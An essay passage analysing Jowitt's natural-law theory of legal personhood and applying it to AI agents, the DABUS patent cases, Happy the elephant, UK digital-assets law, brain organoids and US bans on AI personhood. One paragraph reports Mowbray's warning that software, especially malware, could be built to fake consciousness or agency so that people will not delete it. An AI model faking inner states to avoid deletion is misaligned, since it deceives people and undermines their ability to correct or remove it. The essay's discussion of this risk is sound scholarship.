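Jowitt raised the problem himself in 2019. He considered whether humans have rights because they are conscious, by which he meant being able to act on reasons beyond impulse or programming. He objected that babies and people with late-stage dementia would then be "less human". But a few paragraphs later he endorsed Gewirth's view that we have rights because we can choose what to do beyond impulse or reflex. The two criteria are nearly the same, so the objection applies to both.

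In the *AI & Society* article, published a year later, he avoids this problem by treating agency as a "sufficient, though not necessary" criterion for legal personhood. Every agent must be a legal person, but others may be legal persons too. He uses the same formula in *A constitutivist account of legal personality* (2026), where he also distinguishes the beings that legislators must recognise from those they may choose to recognise.

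This prevents the theory from excluding babies, but it doesn't explain why they must have legal personhood. Gewirth himself argued that beings without full agency have rights in proportion to how closely they approach it. On that view, a newborn might have a weaker claim to rights than an adult chimpanzee, and a much weaker one than a machine that was fully an agent. Most people would find this very hard to accept, which suggests that something besides agency, perhaps the capacity to suffer, also matters.

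### Could an AI agent be an agent?

AI companies call systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision "agents". Suppose a business in 2026 asks an agent to add a payment page to its website, a job that would take a programmer a day. The agent reads the existing code, makes a plan, writes the page and tests it. When a test fails, it identifies the cause and tries a different approach.

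The system seems to meet part of Jowitt's definition. Its behaviour is directed at an end, and it chooses between ways of reaching that end. This is more than a reflex in the ordinary sense of a fixed response to a stimulus. In 2019 Jowitt contrasted acting on reasons with following "programming", but this system acquired its abilities through training, and nobody wrote down the steps it takes.

Other parts of the definition are harder to apply:

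- **Choosing a purpose.** The business chose the payment page. A human programmer also works on what her employer asks for, but she took the job for reasons of her own and can resign. AI systems do sometimes refuse requests, though their developers trained them to, and it is debatable how different this is from a person whose parents taught her not to steal.
- **Desiring an end.** If a desire is just a state that steers behaviour towards a goal, the system may well have one. If it has to involve feeling, or the goal has to matter to the system, then we don't know. Gewirth's argument needs an agent who regards her purpose as worth pursuing, so it can't begin if nothing matters to the system.
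- **Acting for itself.** *Rethinking personhood and agency* defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally and to produce actions that are one's own. It is difficult to say whose actions these are, or even what "one" refers to, when many copies of the same model are working at once.

Jowitt leaves these questions open in his novel beings paper. He assumes what he calls the standard view of agency and says he will not debate whether it is correct. Philosophers usually use that name for the view that agents act intentionally, and often add that agents' beliefs and desires explain their actions. Leaving that debate aside is reasonable in a paper about rights, but whether today's AI systems are agents depends largely on what counts as a belief or a desire. Some of them may already qualify if those terms are read broadly, though perhaps no computer ever will if they are read strictly.

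Even with an agreed definition, it would be hard to know whether a system met it. Each agent makes Gewirth's argument about herself. I know that I have purposes because I am the one acting on them, but I have to infer that you do, usually from your behaviour and your similarity to me. An AI system may behave like a human while being very different inside. Asking it wouldn't help much, because it learned to talk from human writing and might convincingly claim to have purposes whether or not it had any.

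Beyleveld and Pattinson, who supervised Jowitt's doctorate, have argued for caution in cases like this. If we treat a non-agent as an agent, we lose some convenience, but the opposite mistake violates an agent's rights. They conclude that we should treat whatever behaves like an agent as one.

*Moral Status for Malware! The Difficulty of Defining Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Mowbray, 2021), which appeared in the same special section as Jowitt's paper, shows why this could be dangerous. Mowbray discusses how far software and robots already meet some of the proposed criteria for consciousness, and warns that developers can design software to fake them. Malware developers have the strongest incentive to do so, since it is harder to delete a program if people think they owe it something. She fears that malware might become the most common kind of software that people treat as having moral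 status.

Mowbray is writing about consciousness, but the same trick would work for agency. This doesn't refute Jowitt, because a program that fakes agency is not an agent and has no rights under his argument. But courts have to decide cases on evidence, and evidence of agency would be easy to fake. Caution would then cause much more than inconvenience.

One way to reduce the risk is to examine how a system produces its behaviour. Lawrence and Morley report that Henry Shevlin, another contributor to the special section, proposed judging artificial beings by both their behaviour and the cognitive processes that cause it. A program that merely recited lines about its hopes would fail this test. But someone would still have to decide which processes amount to choosing a purpose, and courts would need expert evidence about how systems work when even their developers only partly understand them.

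### An alternative based on coherence

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) instead ask which legal status for AI would keep the law coherent, so that its rules and decisions make sense together. According to their survey, the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. They think this may be manageable for today's copyright and liability disputes, but expect it to cause problems as AI becomes more autonomous and humanlike. For instance, people may want to marry companion robots or leave them money, which the law doesn't allow with objects.

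They also distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them, whereas it recognises natural persons, such as human beings, who have rights because of facts about their nature. Jowitt's AI agent would be a natural person, since he thinks officials would be recognising rights it already had.

One big advantage of the coherence approach over Jowitt's is that lawyers can identify a problem without first establishing whether a robot really chooses its purposes. A robot can cause confusion in the law of marriage or inheritance merely because people treat it as a person. Positivists can also use the approach, because it doesn't require them to say that an incoherent statute is invalid.

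But coherence does little to protect an unpopular agent. A legislature could make the law coherent by declaring that no machine can marry, inherit or own anything, and by enforcing this consistently. Slave codes were sometimes fairly consistent too. Jowitt's theory would condemn a law like this against machines if they were agents, even if it fitted with the rest of the legal system.

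## AI inventors, digital assets and the duties of legislators

If the law must treat every agent as a legal person, either the courts or the legislature must put this into effect. Jowitt has written since 2022 about which of them should do so, and his emphasis has shifted from the courts to the legislature.

### Happy the elephant

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked the New York courts for a writ of habeas corpus to move Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. In June 2022 the state's highest court refused by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that Happy was intelligent and autonomous, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans.

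Jowitt disagreed, pointing out that DiFiore had just cited a passage of the state constitution about the rights of "persons", which does not mention humans. DiFiore also feared that a ruling for Happy would lead to many claims for other animals and unsettle society. Jowitt replied that courts weigh individual cases every day, and that a right to liberty exists to protect individuals from the majority, so keeping the status quo stable is a poor reason to withhold it.

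Finally, DiFiore said the legislature should decide. Jowitt called this an excuse, because legislatures had repeatedly failed to act while animals like Happy suffered. He wanted the courts "to force the legislature's hand".

This is a surprisingly modest demand from a natural lawyer. On Jowitt's theory, if Happy is an agent, the law already requires judges to treat her as a legal person. But in his article he relies on her sentience, or capacity to feel, and on a survey in which 90% of British pet owners called their pet a family member. A positivist could accept both as reasons to change the law. Jowitt was writing for general readers, so he may have chosen arguments they would find familiar.

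He also discussed AI in the article. A Google engineer had recently said publicly that he believed LaMDA, one of the company's AI systems, was sentient, which Google disputed. Jowitt asked whether researchers would need such a system's consent before studying its feelings. He added that Lord Hodge, Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, had said in a 2019 lecture that there was no conceptual problem with recognising an AI as a legal person. In 2023 Lord Hodge was one of five judges who heard a case about an AI inventor.

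### DABUS and the meaning of "inventor"

Stephen Thaler applied for two British patents in 2018, one for a food container and one for a flashing light. He said that he had invented neither, and that the inventor was DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), a machine he had built. He claimed he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine.

The Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". It also requires applicants to identify "the person or persons" they believe to be the inventor and to say how they acquired the right to the patent. In December 2019 the Intellectual Property Office, which grants British patents, decided that DABUS could not be an inventor and that owning the system gave Thaler no right to apply. He lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal.

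The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), which ended the case. Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous court, held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Thaler had argued that whoever owns a machine owns what it produces, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court held that this rule does not apply to inventions because they are not tangible property. It declined to consider whether the law should allow patents for things that machines devise on their own.

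Jowitt criticised the judgment in a 2024 note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. He argues that the wording of the Act left open whether DABUS could be an inventor, and that the court should have faced the policy question. He doesn't argue that DABUS was an inventor. The Act's definition of "inventor" does not contain the word "person". The section about naming the inventor does, but it doesn't say that the person must be human, and companies are also persons in law.

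Lord Kitchin also relied on a 2007 case in which Lord Hoffmann described an inventor as a natural person and attributed this to an earlier judge, Hugh Laddie. Jowitt looked up Laddie's judgment and found no such statement. Laddie had used male pronouns for inventors, but people also use gendered pronouns for things they don't think are human, such as ships.

Jowitt contrasts this with a parallel case in Australia. The first judge there, Jonathan Beach, reasoned that an inventor is whatever does the inventing, just as a dishwasher is whatever washes the dishes. A higher court reversed his decision on the policy ground that patents should reward people for their ingenuity. Jowitt thinks similar openness about policy in London would have made the law more stable as AI improved and alerted Parliament that the question needed its attention.

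He has a good point about the precedents, but the history of the phrase "actual deviser" is stronger evidence for the court's reading. Colin Birss traced that history in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents Trade Marks and Designs* (2021). Under the older law, the "true and first inventor" could be someone who had only imported an invention from abroad. A 1949 Act gave the actual deviser a right to be mentioned in the patent even if "any other person" counted as the inventor for other purposes. Given the word "other", the drafters evidently assumed that the deviser was also a person. The 1977 Act adopted the phrase to exclude importers.

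Jowitt could reply that Parliament was thinking about importers and never considered machines. That is probably true, but it suggests the Act had a settled meaning that Parliament might now want to change.

### Birss as judge and co-author

Jowitt and Birss discuss the case in The Middle Templar. They report that the Court of Appeal restricted inventors to human beings, so DABUS had no right to a patent that could pass to Thaler. Their account of the majority's reasoning is fair, but Birss had dissented.

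Birss agreed with the other two judges that DABUS was not an inventor. "Machines are not persons," he wrote, and he saw no need to examine the policy arguments. But he thought applicants only had to state honestly whom they believed to be the inventor, and Thaler honestly believed that no human was. The right to a patent also does not have to start with the inventor, since an employer can own an employee's invention from the moment it is made. Birss would have let the applications go ahead with no inventor named.

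That solution makes AI personhood unnecessary for patents, because the owner can get the patent while the machine remains a thing. In the later article, Birss and Jowitt are more open to legal personhood. They suggest that recognising an AI system as an inventor could amount to giving it a limited form of legal personhood, attached to that status alone. A future machine might hold one kind of transferable right and no other rights or duties. They see nothing alarming in this if "legal person" is just a label. But the everyday meaning of "person" is hard to put aside, so they think it might be better for the legislature to deal with the matter.

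Jowitt's natural law theory permits all of this but does little to support it. A machine does not need a patent to act, so on his theory lawmakers are normally free to decide either way. The case note also uses the positivist H. L. A. Hart's idea that words have an "open texture", which leaves their application uncertain in unusual cases. The article with Birss reports, without disputing it, the common view that officials have absolute discretion over legal personhood, although Jowitt had argued in 2020 that they must recognise every agent. Perhaps he left this argument out because he was writing with a judge who did not share his theory.

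### Digital assets

Jowitt next raised the question with Parliament, after the House of Lords called for evidence on the Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill. English law traditionally divides personal property into things in possession, such as bicycles, and things in action, which are claims the owner can enforce in court, such as debts. Cryptocurrency tokens do not fit easily into either. The Bill was meant to confirm that such assets can still be property.

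Jowitt (2025), in *Digital Assets*, warned that if algorithms were property, the law would unintentionally treat them as incapable of conceiving inventions, because in his view calling something property means it cannot be an active legal person. The Intellectual Property Office had been willing to accept in 2019 that algorithms could conceive inventions. He suggested that Parliament could either specify more precisely which digital assets it meant or add a clause to preserve any legal personhood connected with conceiving inventions.

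The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which became law that December, makes neither change. But the Act gives little cause for his worry. Its only substantive section provides that a thing "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights" merely because it falls outside the two traditional categories. This removes one obstacle to owning digital things, but it does not make any algorithm property. A court could still hold that a particular system cannot be owned for another reason, such as that it is a person.

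The long title also became more cautious. Parallel Parliament's *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* records that the Bill was originally about things "capable of being" objects of property rights. The final Act refers instead to things "not prevented from being" such objects.

Jowitt also seems to have misread the Intellectual Property Office. It accepted that DABUS had created the inventions because it could not question Thaler's account of the facts in those proceedings. It did not find that algorithms can invent, and it still refused to treat DABUS as an inventor. By the time of the Bill, the Supreme Court had ruled that no machine could be an inventor, so algorithms had no existing status to lose.

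The premise that property cannot be a person is also doubtful. Enslaved people in the American South were property, yet courts tried and punished them for crimes, and so treated them as having legal duties. Jowitt's own proposed clause assumed that an algorithm could be property and still have limited legal personhood.

### Core and penumbral legal persons

In April 2026 Jowitt returned to his theory of law in "A constitutivist account of legal personality", published in *Theory and Practice of Legislation*. Constitutivism is the view that moral principles follow from what it is to be an agent, and Gewirth's argument is one example. Jowitt objects that existing accounts treat the recognition of legal personhood as a social fact separable from morality, and so assume legal positivism.

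Liebman (2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. On the bundle theory, which Liebman takes from Kurki, legal personhood is a cluster of specific features, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. A lawyer applying either theory to an elephant would look at how officials treat her, but neither theory requires officials to treat her differently.

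However, a positivist would not be embarrassed by the charge, and not all of Jowitt's opponents depend on positivism. The Austrian scholar Hiebaum (2025) argues that moral status is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood, either in the law as it is or as it should be. Someone could accept Hiebaum's claim about how the law should be without taking any view on what makes a rule valid.

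Jowitt's alternative is a scheme with two tiers:

- **Core legal persons** are moral patients, which means that we owe them moral duties. Legislators must recognise them as legal persons.
- **Penumbral legal persons** are beings or entities that are not moral patients. Officials may recognise them or not, as they choose.

Jowitt therefore agrees with Hiebaum that moral status is not necessary for legal personhood, but disagrees about whether it is sufficient. The scheme depends heavily on who counts as a moral patient. If only agents count, newborn babies would be in the second tier, and a legislature could deny them legal personhood. Jowitt needs a wider account of moral patients to prevent this.

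He accepts that, on this view, legal personhood is partly "mind-independent", because whether a being belongs in the core depends on what it is, not on what officials believe. He ends the article by using case studies to explore whether this is workable. According to Wildy, a 2026 book by Claudio Novelli takes the opposite view, that people develop the category from their experience and culture, usually around the central case of an adult citizen of sound mind.

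On Jowitt's account, Happy is a legal person if she is a moral patient, even though the New York courts ruled otherwise. Her lawyers could then argue that the judges misunderstood the law as well as treated her badly, though this would not free her from the zoo.

Jowitt has argued that an AI system must be a legal person if it is an agent, which puts such a system in the core. Readers can infer from his definitions how his scheme would apply to companies, rivers and today's AI systems.

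A company would most naturally be penumbral. We owe duties to its employees and shareholders, but not to the company itself, so Parliament can create companies and abolish them. But some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, think well-organised groups are agents in their own right. If they are correct, Jowitt's argument might give companies rights that no legislature could remove. He could avoid this by saying that a company has no purposes beyond those of the people who run it.

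A river is an easier case because it has no purposes. New Zealand's Parliament was free to make the Whanganui River a legal person and could reverse that decision without wronging the river, though doing so would wrong the Māori people who regard the river as an ancestor and negotiated its status with the government.

An AI system that is not an agent would be penumbral too. A legislature could let it hold a patent for convenience and later reverse that decision. But AI companies update their systems often, and a system might become an agent without anybody noticing. Its legal status would then change without any new legislation.

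### Brain organoids

Lab-grown brain tissue is harder to classify. Researchers use these neural organoids to study diseases and test drugs, and sometimes graft them into animals. In *The Moral and Legal Status of Human Neural Organoids*, Jowitt (2024) welcomes the prospect that they will reduce the number of animals used in laboratories. But the reason to use fewer animals is that they feel pain, and if organoids came to feel pain too, researchers would have recreated the problem. He therefore wants regulation in place before that happens, and suggests considering the principles that already guide animal research: replacement, reduction and refinement.

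He draws this lesson partly from Happy's case. Pichl, Ranisch and colleagues (2023) summarise his argument in *Ethical, legal and social aspects of human cerebral organoids and their governance*, which Jowitt co-wrote with 22 others. The New York courts accepted that Happy had a moral claim, but would not enforce it because she was property. Jowitt concludes that the law is deficient when it leaves a moral claim unenforced in this way, and that legislatures should settle the status of new medical technologies early.

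In the 2024 briefing he adds that judges in several countries say they lack the expertise and authority to decide such questions. He had been much less sympathetic when DiFiore deferred to the legislature. The two positions are compatible if legislators should act first and judges should step in when they fail. But under the theory in his doctorate, a rule that denied Happy a right she was owed as an agent would not be law at all.

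Some experts see less urgency. Pichl and colleagues report that a working group of Germany's national academy of sciences considered existing German law sufficient for the short and medium term, because the group saw no possibility of conscious organoids in the foreseeable future. It would also be hard to tell if an organoid had become conscious, because organoids exhibit no behaviour and researchers developed the available measures of consciousness for humans.

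Today's organoids almost certainly do not choose purposes, so they would be penumbral under an agency test. But a future organoid might feel pain and be unable to do anything about it. Jowitt bases his case for regulation on sentience, but Gewirth's argument is about agency, so Jowitt has to connect the two before he can say that legislators must recognise such an organoid. He could argue that a being in pain wants the pain to stop, and that this want is at least the beginning of a purpose.

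German law would present a further problem, because the constitution protects the freedom of science and lets legislators restrict it only to protect other constitutional rights or interests. Organoids have no such rights, and protecting them, unlike protecting animals, is not a constitutional aim. Pichl and colleagues cite the view that Germany would have to amend its constitution to protect organoids as it protects animals. Under Jowitt's theory, legislators would have to recognise an organoid that became a core legal person, regardless of the constitution.

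Jowitt was a member of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group on the ethics and governance of neural organoids, which published its report in May 2026. According to Newcastle University, his planned second monograph is titled *Legal personality: a constitutivist approach*, so it will presumably expand on the 2026 article.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators, by contrast, have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI and animals. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, a member of the Idaho House of Representatives, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then became the first state to legislate that AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for such entities.

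The sponsor of Utah's law said that it identified personhood with being human, "and that's it", but companies kept their legal personhood in both Utah and Idaho. Liebman thinks the laws show that legislators use the concept of personhood to express their views about who should matter. A bill in North Dakota would have excluded companies from personhood as well, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing it. The exception for companies may give AI an indirect route to legal personhood. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that operate through AI.

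Under Jowitt's theory, Idaho and Utah may both refuse legal personhood to rivers and to AI systems that are not agents. The difference in the two laws' wording would matter if an AI system became an agent. In his theory, officials grant legal personhood to penumbral persons but only recognise it in core persons, who are already entitled to it. A judge who accepted this could therefore hold that Idaho's ban on granting personhood did not apply to an AI agent. Utah's law also bans recognising personhood, so the judge would have to hold it partly invalid. It is hard to imagine a court in either state ruling this way.

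Liebman found that the laws' supporters relied on misinformation, and urges courts not to leave questions of legal personhood to legislatures. Jowitt made a similar argument about Happy. Liebman's position fits less well with the article Jowitt wrote with Birss, which mentions Utah as an example of a legislature that had addressed the question.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The Commission raised legal personhood for AI systems as a radical option, partly because an autonomous system might cause harm for which nobody was liable, but did not propose adopting it.
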